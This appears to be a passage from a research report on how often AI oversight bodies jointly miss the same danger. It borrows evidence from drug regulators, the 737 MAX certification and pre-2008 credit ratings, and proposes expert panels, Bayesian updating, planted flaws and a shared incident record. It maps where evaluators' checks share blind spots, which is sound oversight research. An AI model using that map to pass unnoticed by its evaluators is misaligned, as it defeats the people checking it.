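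The record should improve for recent drugs, because both agencies now publish their decisions. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, count 347 new drugs that both agencies approved from 2013 to 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. If the 347 turn out to be dangerous as often as the Canadian drugs did (19 in 528), both agencies will have missed the danger in about 12 of them. We can't treat the 227 drugs that only one agency approved as caught by the other, because in many cases the company presumably never applied there.

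### Approvals with a test attached

The data on American cancer drugs come closer still to a proper record. Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a drug be sold based on early evidence and requires a further trial to confirm that it works. That trial provides ground truth whether or not anyone has been harmed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* followed 167 such approvals. By August 2024, 102 had become regular approvals, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open, so 23% of the settled cases were withdrawals.

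*Withdrawn accelerated approvals for cancer indications in the USA* reports that nine of 23 withdrawn US approvals (39%) still had EU authorisation for a similar use in April 2023. The chance that the EU also approved a use the FDA later withdrew is therefore at least 39%. It could be higher because the EU may have approved others and later dropped them, and some companies may never have applied there. These cases are mostly drugs that failed to work rather than hidden dangers, and the EU may have had good reasons to keep some of the drugs.

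The arrangement is still worth copying. An AI evaluator's verdict on a model could come with a date for a second, more thorough test, with better tools and more computing power. If every evaluator that reviewed the model saved its first verdict, the second test would show which of them had been wrong.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. In both crashes, the single sensor that MCAS relied on gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

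Boeing's engineers had assessed the aircraft's safety, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified it, and other countries' authorities had accepted it for their own airlines. But Boeing employees did much of the FAA's work, because American law allows the agency to delegate certification tasks to a manufacturer's staff, who are supposed to act on the agency's behalf.

The FAA asked experts from NASA, its own staff and nine other aviation authorities to examine the 737 MAX's certification. Their panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in October 2019. It found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function in the certification documents. Boeing had changed MCAS late in development to act at low speed and move the tail much further, without fully updating the safety assessments. The FAA knew too little about the software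 to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept assuming that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew of the test and didn't report it to the agency.

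*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what past disasters can teach about AI, describes a weak argument that regulators accepted about the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing pointed to the good record of a similar system in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX had important differences that pilots weren't told about. Any number of reviewers who trusted that argument would have made the same error.

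The foreign authorities relied on the FAA in turn. Under agreements between countries, an authority usually accepts most of the certification done by the manufacturer's home authority and examines selected items itself. If an authority re-examines one item in ten, accepts the rest and misses 20% of the dangers in what it examines, the probability that it misses a danger the first authority missed is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 92%. Even an authority that caught every danger in the items it examined would miss 90% of the dangers the first authority missed.

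The authorities did differ in how they responded, though. After the second crash, China and the EU, which had no certificates of their own to defend, grounded the MAX on 11 and 12 March 2019 respectively, while the FAA waited until 13 March. According to the House committee, FAA analysts had estimated after the first crash that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it, and the agency had let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. So by the second crash the FAA had found the danger and judged it tolerable for the time being.

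This evidence covers one aircraft and one fault, so it doesn't give a rate. Nobody has published a list of the faults that the FAA missed and a foreign authority caught when it examined selected items itself. Such a list could exist, since authorities exchange technical questions when they accept each other's certificates. It would be the aviation equivalent of the four drugs that the FDA turned down.

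### Mortgage securities before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them in slices, called tranches, with different levels of risk. Investors relied on ratings from three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, and many tranches had ratings from two or all three. The top rating, triple-A, meant the agency thought a loss was very unlikely.

*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), written by a commission that Congress set up, found that Moody's gave triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those from 2006, 83% later lost that rating. The commission traced the errors to causes that would have affected any agency working the same way. Moody's had built its models on years of rising house prices and gave little weight to a nationwide fall. The agencies also relied on loan data from the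 banks and didn't check individual loans.

Another checker, a company called Clayton, saw part of the problem when banks hired it to examine samples of the loans they were buying. According to the commission, 28% of the loans Clayton examined between January 2006 and June 2007 fell short of the required standards, and banks accepted 39% of those anyway. Clayton's findings didn't reach the investors who depended on the other checkers.

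The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, so an agency that was too strict could lose the business to a competitor. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, and more severely, than tranches rated by several.

It is tempting to conclude that a second agency caught bad securities. The same pattern could arise if banks simply asked several agencies and published only the favourable answers, a practice known as rating shopping. Suppose there are 900 sound securities and 100 bad ones, and that two agencies, working independently, each give a top rating to 95% of the sound ones and 50% of the bad ones. Every unfavourable rating stays private:

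| Top ratings published | Sound | Bad | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both agencies | 812 | 25 | 3% |
| From one agency only | 86 | 50 | 37% |
| None | 2 | 25 | 92% |

A missing second rating is then a warning, because the second agency may have said no. But investors can't tell whether it said no or was never asked. In this example, the published ratings never disagree, although each agency catches half of the bad securities that the other lets through. Benmelech and Dlugosz's result suggests that the agencies' verdicts weren't perfectly correlated, since otherwise shopping would rarely produce a tranche with just one good rating, but it can't show how strong the correlation was.

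Many of the 45,000 securities defaulted, but mostly together, when house prices fell. A joint miss rate computed from them would therefore provide little more evidence about how often agencies miss the same danger than a single case would. The first section's notes on credit risk treat a recession as a background variable that affects every borrower, and here there was effectively one draw of that variable. The 13 drugs are more informative because drugs fail at different times and for different reasons.

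### Inquiries start from failures

Both inquiries began with a disaster that would probably not have happened if any of the checks had worked, so investigators were bound to find that each had failed. Similarly, the corroded reactor at Davis-Besse entered the nuclear record because checks had missed the corrosion. An estimate based only on such reports would put the conditional miss probability at 100% for any set of oversight bodies, however good.

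Suppose two bodies each miss 20% of 1,000 real dangers, with a correlation of 0.3. The first misses 200. The second also misses 88 of these, so the true conditional miss probability is 44%, and it catches the other 112. If every joint miss leads to a public inquiry but only one catch in ten gets into print, the record shows 88 joint misses and about 11 catches. Anyone counting from the record would get 89%. The general correction is

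true odds = recorded odds × (share of catches published / share of joint misses published)

where the odds are joint misses divided by catches. Here the recorded odds are about 7.9, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.79, or 44%. The correction is easy once somebody knows the two shares. In aviation and finance nobody does, and for AI the shares probably differ between companies.

The bias also affects the causes that inquiries name. The House committee blamed delegation, with good reason, but Boeing's employees had also done delegated work on aircraft that never crashed because of a design fault. To learn whether delegation makes joint misses more common, researchers would need to compare how much of the checking was delegated on aircraft or systems that failed and on ones that turned out safe. Epidemiologists do this with case-control studies, in which they compare people who have a disease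 with similar people who don't. Such a study could show that a shared feature triples the odds of a joint miss, but not how common joint misses are. For AI oversight, researchers could compare models on which several evaluators missed a danger with models on which one of them caught it, and check how often the evaluators had used the same contractor, judge or test set.

The drug record has the opposite selection bias. A drug enters the table only if somebody noticed the harm, and Bindel and Seifert point out that rare harms are easier to detect in drugs that many people take. Both regulators may never have noticed some dangers in little-used drugs, so the true conditional miss probability may be higher than the table suggests.

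### Carrying a rate from one field to another

Scholars disagree about how much AI governance can learn from other fields. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly from weapons and arms control. Hatz reports that critics such as Stewart and Sepasspour object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do most of the research, and that its development is fast and uncertain. They also object that experts disagree about its risks.

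Hatz defends the analogy because most of its uses don't depend on close similarity. People can use it to find concepts for describing a problem, learn which policies have failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She thinks a difference can also be informative if it explains why a policy won't work for AI. These are good reasons to read about the 737 MAX, but they don't justify applying a 50% conditional miss probability from drug regulators to AI evaluators, because that does depend on close similarity.

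For a rate to carry over, the features that produced it have to be present in both fields. These seem to matter most:

| Feature | Medicines | 737 MAX | Mortgage securities | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the evidence comes from | The maker's trials | The manufacturer | The bank selling the loans | Partly the developer, partly the evaluators' own tests |
| Can the reviewed company choose its reviewer? | No | No, but its own staff do part of the work | Yes | Mostly yes |
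| Can the second body stop the product? | Yes, in its own market | Yes, in its own country | No | Rarely |
| Does one body see the other's verdict first? | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| How the truth comes out | Harm to patients, over years | Crashes | Defaults, mostly at once | Incidents, or not at all |

AI oversight most resembles credit rating in that the party under review can choose its reviewer. Outside assessment of AI is mostly voluntary, so a developer that disliked an evaluator's verdict could hire a different one next time. Drug regulation is the least similar in this respect, because a company that wants to sell in the EU can't take its application to another regulator. Yet drug regulation is the only one of the three fields with a usable estimate of how often reviewers miss the same danger.

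The direction of the error is easier to judge than its size. AI evaluators depend more on the developer's goodwill than drug regulators do, which probably makes their joint misses more common. But some AI evaluators run their own tests, unlike the FDA and EMA for the most part, which should make joint misses rarer. The estimate also depends on which figure the analyst takes from the drug data. If AI reviewers each miss 20% of dangers, and she uses the correlations from the drug table, which run from 0 to 0.61, she gets a conditional miss probability between 20% and 69%. If she uses the conditional miss probability from the drug data instead, she gets 50%, but this assumes that AI reviewers miss dangers about as often as drug regulators do. The discount weights in the next section set the fraction of a case that such borrowed evidence counts as.

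Kroll and colleagues defend comparisons with past disasters more strongly than Hatz does. They argue that older thinking about safety applies to AI despite its novelty, and they find that the Challenger explosion, the 2008 crisis and present AI systems share the organisational failings of hidden risks, rushed work and rewards for the wrong things. But they also criticise risk estimates that multiply the failure probabilities of separate components, particularly when the manufacturer supplies the probabilities. They argue that accidents come from how the parts of a system interact, and can happen when no part has failed.

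If they are right, even a well-measured conditional miss probability would leave out dangers that fall outside every body's task. Boeing, the FAA and the foreign authorities could each have done all the checking the rules assigned to them without anyone checking how MCAS, its sensor and a startled pilot would interact. Under the first section's strict definition, a body misses only what it was in a position to find, so such a danger isn't a miss by any of them. Analysts have to count these dangers separately. The drug record has few of them because a regulator reviews the whole medicine.

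## Expert judgement and Bayesian updating

Drug regulators provide a usable rate, although they are a different kind of reviewer from AI oversight bodies. The AI incidents of 2026 involve the relevant kind of reviewer, but there are only a handful. Someone therefore has to judge how far either source applies to AI oversight. Engineers and scientists make such judgements through formal procedures known as expert elicitation, which produce a probability distribution that analysts can update as evidence arrives.

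### How a panel arrives at a probability

An early large use of expert judgement was the NRC's 1990 study NUREG-1150, which estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities for the study over several years. Nobody could measure these quantities directly because such accidents had hardly ever happened. The study gave every expert on a panel equal weight.

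The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed a different rule in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Each expert first answers calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below her lowest value, nine between her lowest and middle values, nine between her middle and highest, and one above her highest. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate by chance at least as far from that pattern as the expert did. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 scores 0.97. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 4, 6, 5 and 5, which score about 0.001. The method multiplies the calibration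 score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can look calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product sets the expert's weight, but experts below a calibration cut-off get no weight.

If these two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get more than 99% of the weight. A panel of ten can therefore end up reporting the opinions of only one or two people.

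The IDEA protocol is a cheaper procedure that works remotely. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe its steps:

1. Each expert studies the question and makes an estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates as a group.
3. Each expert can then change the estimate.
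4. The analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a percentage confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, not to produce agreement.

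### Asking about two bodies at once

Both procedures were designed mainly for single quantities. A panel on joint misses has to judge how two bodies' results go together, and the question needs careful wording. For example:

*A developer's safety team reviewed a model and missed a danger that was really there. An outside evaluator then tested the same model for the same kind of danger for three weeks, with the access an ordinary user has. What is the chance that the evaluator missed it too?*

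This asks for the conditional miss probability directly. Experimental evidence only weakly supports the usual argument for this form, which is that people find correlation coefficients hard to judge. In two experiments in 2000, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six ways of asking about dependence, including asking for a correlation, a joint probability and a conditional probability. According to the survey *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), their main result was that asking for the correlation is a reasonable approach. A 2017 review by Werner and colleagues found plenty of guidance on eliciting single quantities but very little on eliciting dependence.

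There is still a good arithmetical reason to prefer the conditional question for oversight bodies. When each body either misses a danger or finds it, the two miss rates limit how high the correlation between their misses can be. If one body misses 10% of dangers and the other misses 40%, the correlation can't exceed 0.41, even if the better body misses only dangers that the worse one also misses. An expert who answers 0.6 has given an impossible value and probably won't notice.

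Conditional probabilities are bounded too, but the bounds are easier to see. In the same example, the better body misses 10% of all dangers and the worse one misses 40%, so the better body can miss at most 25% of the dangers that the worse one misses.

Asking experts for both the correlation between two bodies' misses and the conditional miss probability takes little effort and catches mistakes. Suppose an expert says that each body misses 20% of dangers, that the correlation is 0.2, and that the second body misses half of what the first misses. The first two answers imply a conditional miss probability of 36%, while the first and third imply a correlation of 0.375. The facilitator can show her the mismatch and ask which answer she wants to keep.

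When experts estimate how often three bodies all miss the same danger, the third question must ask how likely the third body is to miss a danger that both of the others missed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked experts for the chance that each step of a cyberattack succeeds, given that the step before it succeeded. Mentioning only the previous step works if an attacker can't reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But an evaluator can miss a danger that the developer found, so a question that mentions only the evaluator's miss doesn't establish that the developer missed it too. In the earlier example, where one danger in ten was hard, the second body missed 62% of the dangers the first missed, but a third would miss 88% of those the first two both missed. An analyst who used 62% again would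 estimate that all three miss 5.1% of dangers, when the true figure is 7.3%.

Experts can also estimate what share of dangers are hard, and how often a body misses a hard one and an easy one. The analyst can then calculate the dependence from these estimates. The first section's figures, with 20% of dangers hard, gave a conditional miss probability of 65%. If the panel thinks that only 10% are hard, that probability falls to 53%. Murray and colleagues also recommend adding the shared cause to the model when several events depend on it, although their own model leaves out some dependencies for simplicity. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events.

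### Scoring the defences instead

When British reactor analysts have few failures to count, they can also estimate dependence with the Unified Partial Method. They rate eight defences against shared failures, including physical separation, diversity of equipment, and safety culture. Each rating carries points, and the total gives the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that would also disable its partners. The method's designers set the points by judgement, so an analyst only has to judge how good each defence is.

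A version for AI oversight might look like this, with points invented for illustration:

| What the two bodies have in common | Shared | Partly shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of dangers to look for | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Tests and tools | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Sight of the other's results before the verdict | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| AI judge that grades the runs | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
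| Source of money | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

An evaluator might have its own tests and a partly different list of dangers, but use the developer's AI judge, have read the developer's results and be paid by the developer. Its score would be 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65. If it otherwise misses 20% of dangers, it misses 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 72% of what the developer misses. If it switched to another judge and recorded its verdict before reading the developer's results, its score would fall to 0.34 and it would miss 47% of the dangers the developer misses.

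The method makes the panel state how much it thinks each kind of separation is worth, so others can check those numbers later. It also assumes that the points for each kind can be added together, which may be wrong, because a separate set of tests helps little if the evaluator copies the developer's list of dangers.

### What AI risk panels have produced

No expert panel seems to have estimated how often AI oversight bodies miss the same danger yet. The closest work estimates how much AI helps cybercriminals, and it shows what such a panel could expect.

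Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, ran a two-hour online workshop using IDEA. They showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance that a criminal group could develop and deploy malware with the help of an AI model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The baseline without AI was 25%. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

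Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers dropped two of those for misreading the questions. The experts worked in two groups. One reasoned that a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill. The other reasoned that real malware development is messier than the puzzles. On the fourth puzzle, final answers ranged from 55% to 60% in the first group and were all 33% in the second. Both groups had seen the same evidence, so they disagreed mostly about how well a test predicts real attacks. A panel on oversight would probably split in the same way over how well an experiment with AI judges applies to institutions.

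The participants also asked what defences the victim had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. The equivalent questions for oversight are how much access the evaluator had and how late an evaluator can find a danger before it counts as a miss. The organisers should settle both before anyone gives an estimate.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts for the larger study, and nine took part. Each answered about 50 questions in each of two rounds, with a moderated discussion in between. Some experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, perhaps because they were aware of the disagreement, while others hardly widened theirs. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline he was supposed to start from. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This is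 mildly encouraging for a panel on joint misses, which would estimate only probabilities, although probabilities also leave less room to disagree because they can't exceed 100%. Murray and colleagues advise against using the study's exact numbers for decisions.

Because experts are scarce, the same study tried replacing them with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, each instructed to play a particular specialist. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compounded in the risk model, so the humans' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

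Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked panels of five simulated experts to predict it from the other agents' results. The panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the other agents' average. When the panels weren't given the names of the agents and tasks, their predictions were little better than noise. The panels' stated ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the set of tasks.

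When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the workshop's questions, GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of the first human group's on average, while the two human groups were almost 17 points apart. The model's agreement with the first group is weak evidence of accuracy, since nobody knows which human group was right. Predicting a benchmark score is also much easier than estimating joint misses, because there are 20 similar scores to compare it with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists getting well-calibrated estimates from specialists among the field's unsolved problems.

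### When the whole panel has the same blind spot

The people who know most about how AI reviews go wrong work for the bodies that do the reviewing. The named participants in the 2025 workshop included Omer Nevo of Irregular and two employees of the UK AI Security Institute. Such people would be obvious choices for a panel on joint misses, but they would probably share their employers' ideas about which dangers matter. If they are all too optimistic for the same reason, averaging their answers does not remove the bias. The formula for the effective number of AI judges also applies to experts, so five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

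Simulated experts are worse in this respect. Lorenz and Fritz found that different specialists played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, whereas the same specialist played by different models differed by 4.8. After the panel saw a summary of its own answers, the first gap shrank to 0.5 points, but the second fell only to 4.4. Five specialists played by one model are therefore nearly equivalent to one expert.

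Using two companies' models doesn't always help either, because the AI experts that would estimate common-cause failures can share an error themselves. In one task, the briefing listed the share of ransomware victims who pay (30%) and the average amount paid by those who do ($550,000). Although the question was about the amount, four of the five GPT-5.1 experts and four of the five Claude experts multiplied the two figures and started from the product. The human experts' answers didn't show this error, and clearer wording removed most of it.

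A supporter of Cooke's method can reply that it needs some of the experts to be well calibrated but doesn't need them to be independent. Calibration questions also let the analyst find out whether every expert's ranges are too narrow before using their answers. For oversight, the questions could come from unpublished results, such as how often one AI judge repeated another's mistakes on a new dataset, or how many of the drugs one regulator withdrew last year had been approved by another.

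The reply is only partly convincing. Weighting can favour the better experts on a panel but can't supply knowledge that none of them has. According to Corcoran, few if any reactor engineers could have foreseen the operators' mistake at Three Mile Island, and questions about pump failure rates wouldn't have identified those who could. Weighting can also make little difference. Lorenz and Fritz report that in a 2019 study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the weighted and unweighted estimates for 2050 under strong warming were about the same.

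Calibration questions still seem worth the effort because they can at least reveal an overconfident panel. Simulated panels are a cheap way to test a question's wording before people see it. The first-round answers from a simulated panel of several companies' models are a better guide to uncertainty than the panel's final agreement.

### Updating the panel's estimate

Suppose a panel puts the conditional miss probability at 50% and is 80% confident that the true value lies between 28% and 72%. A Beta(4, 4) distribution fits these answers. It carries the same weight as data on eight dangers that the first body missed, four of which the second body also missed.

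The next step adds five indirect cases, three of which are joint misses. These could be the four AI incidents under the strict coding, plus one danger that an outside tester caught before release. They are indirect because none quite matches the situation being estimated. For example, the Canadian government wasn't reviewing an AI model.

A discount weight expresses this. At a weight of 0.5, two indirect cases count as much as one direct case. The three joint misses add 1.5 to the first number and the two catches add 1 to the second, so the first section's updating rule gives Beta(5.5, 5), with a mean of 52%. Other weights hardly change the answer:

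| Discount weight | Posterior | Mean | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the cases) | Beta(4, 4) | 50% | 18–82% |
| 0.25 | Beta(4.75, 4.5) | 51% | 21–81% |
| 0.5 | Beta(5.5, 5) | 52% | 24–80% |
| 1 (count them in full) | Beta(7, 6) | 54% | 28–79% |

The prior still has more influence than the evidence, because it counts as eight cases and the evidence, at a weight of 0.5, counts as only two and a half. After the same cases, a more optimistic panel with a prior of Beta(2, 6) would estimate 33%, and a pessimistic one with Beta(6, 2) would estimate 71%.

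Experts can also supply the weight. The facilitator asks them how many cases of this kind would change their minds as much as one direct case. If they say four, each such case gets a weight of 0.25.

Analysts must update a panel's estimate only on cases the panel has not already taken into account. Any expert who joins a panel now has read about the break-in at Hugging Face, and her 50% estimate probably reflects it, so updating on it would count it twice. Analysts can either put the incidents in the briefing and leave them out of the update, or ask the panel for the estimate it would have given a year earlier and then update on the incidents. The first option is safer, since few people can set aside what they already know.

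Large experiments need a different kind of discount. The correlation among the nine AI judges implied that one would repeat about half of another's errors. If a judge made 200 errors, a weight of 0.5 per error would add 100 cases and swamp everything else. But the main doubt is whether AI judges resemble oversight bodies at all, and more items do nothing to settle that. The analyst should therefore limit the weight of the whole study. If she thinks the two rates could easily differ by an amount d, in the sense of a standard deviation, then near 50% the study is worth at most

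0.25 / d²

direct cases, however many items it has. For a difference of 30 percentage points, that is about three cases. For 10 points, it is 25.

A combined estimate then needs only addition. The weights here are illustrative, and the medicines row leaves out the drugs whose danger the American and European regulators still disagree about:

| Evidence | Joint misses | Discount | Adds to joint misses | Adds to catches |
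|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's prior | | | 4 | 4 |
| AI incidents and one early catch | 3 of 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Medicines | 4 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| AI judges | About half | Limited to 3 cases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 8 | 7.5 |

The mean of Beta(8, 7.5) is 52% and its 95% range is 28% to 75%. The evidence has narrowed the panel's range by about a quarter and left its middle unchanged. The close agreement between the rows is weaker support than it appears, because the incidents and drugs could have been coded in several ways and the AI judges' figure depends on an assumed miss rate of 20%. The range also does not account for selection effects in the incident and drug records, so the true figure might lie outside it.

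### Reporting a range of priors

When a panel splits into two camps, as the 2025 workshop did, a single prior hides the split. In *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013) instead use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest resulting estimates.

Their motivating example is a group of four components with 36 recorded failure events, of which 35 were single failures, one was double, and none involved all four. One reasonable prior puts the share of events in which all four fail at 0.1%, and another puts it at 2.5%, more than 20 times higher. The data aren't enough to tell which is more accurate.

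In their method, the analyst gives a range for the prior mean t and a range for the prior's strength s, measured in cases. After k joint misses in n cases, each pair of values gives a posterior mean of

(k + s × t) / (n + s)

and the analyst reports the smallest and the largest. Troffaes and colleagues suggest strengths between 1 and 10. They also offer a way to choose the upper value, which for oversight bodies would be the number of catches in a row that would halve the panel's highest estimate of the conditional miss probability.

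Suppose the two camps think the conditional miss probability is 30% and 70%. Weighting the five indirect cases at 0.5 gives n = 2.5 and k = 1.5. The lowest answer is then (1.5 + 10 × 0.3) / 12.5 = 36% and the highest is (1.5 + 10 × 0.7) / 12.5 = 68%. The single prior's 52% is inside this range, but moderate disagreement about the prior affects the estimate far more than the five incidents do. The range covers only the possible means, and each prior in the set has its own uncertainty, so it isn't a 95% range.

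The range narrows as direct cases accumulate. After 100 such cases with 55 joint misses, it would run from 53% to 56%, and the two camps would nearly agree.

Unlike an ordinary prior, the set of priors also gives a wider range when the evidence contradicts the panel. Ten direct cases with five joint misses give a range of 40% to 60%. Ten with only one joint miss, fewer than either camp expected, give a range of 12% to 40%. Regulators should probably see this kind of range rather than a single figure, at least until someone has collected enough direct cases that the choice of prior no longer matters.

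### How much data would be enough

For a conditional miss probability p estimated from n dangers that the first body missed, the standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n). Near 50%, a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 0.25 / 0.05² = 100 such dangers. If the first body misses 20% of dangers, researchers need about 500 known dangers to get them:

| Standard error | Dangers the first body missed | Known dangers, if it misses 20% | Known dangers, if it misses 5% |
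|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25 | 125 | 500 |
| 5 points | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 625 | 3,125 | 12,500 |

Researchers will not find 500 known dangers that arose naturally, but they could plant flaws in test models. The better the first body is at catching flaws, the more of them researchers need to plant, so the strongest safety teams would be the most expensive to study.

Testing whether two bodies miss dangers independently takes less data than estimating how strongly their misses are correlated. Suppose each body misses 20% of dangers. Of 25 dangers that the first body missed, the second would miss about five on average if the bodies were independent and 11 if the correlation were 0.3. If they were independent, there would be a less than 5% chance of the second missing at least nine, so a result that high would make independence hard to believe. With a correlation of 0.3,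 the chance would be over 80%. The first body would miss about 25 of 125 planted flaws, so 125 would usually be enough to reject independence if the correlation were 0.3, but not to estimate the correlation well.

Estimating how often a third body misses what two others have missed takes more known flaws, because only the flaws that both missed count as cases. If the first body misses 20% of flaws and the second misses half of those, it takes 1,000 known flaws to get 100 cases for the third. More flaws are also needed when many are of the same kind in the same model, because these tend to be missed or found together. If the 100 cases came in five groups of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would give only as much information as about 34 independent cases, and the standard error would be almost 9 percentage points instead of 5. Researchers should therefore spread the flaws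 over many models and kinds of danger.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewing his own estimates would notice false ones. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. They conclude that the reviewing process works, but three cases are too few to show that.

### What a shared record would contain

Planted flaws, incidents and later discoveries could all go into one record, provided every body used the same fields:

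| Field | Why the estimate needs it |
|---|---|
| The danger, its category and the model version | To tell whether two bodies faced the same danger |
| How anyone knows it was real: planted flaw, later test or actual harm | Ground truth |
| How the case came into the record | To correct for cases that rarely get published |
| When the danger arose and when each body found it | To separate catches from late finds |
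| Every body that looked, including those that found nothing | The denominator |
| Each body's access, number of attempts and computing budget | To separate misses from gaps in access |
| Each body's first verdict, dated, before it saw anyone else's | To detect influence between bodies |
| Contractors, tests, AI judges and funding that the bodies had in common | To estimate what each kind of sharing costs |
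| The code (caught, late or missed) and who assigned it | To let others recode disputed cases |
| The discount weight and the reason for it | To let others repeat the update |
| Whether a panel saw the case before giving its prior | To avoid counting it twice |

An evaluator could fill in most of this on the day it finishes a review. The ground-truth entry may stay blank for years, and until someone fills it in, the review shouldn't count as a catch or a miss.
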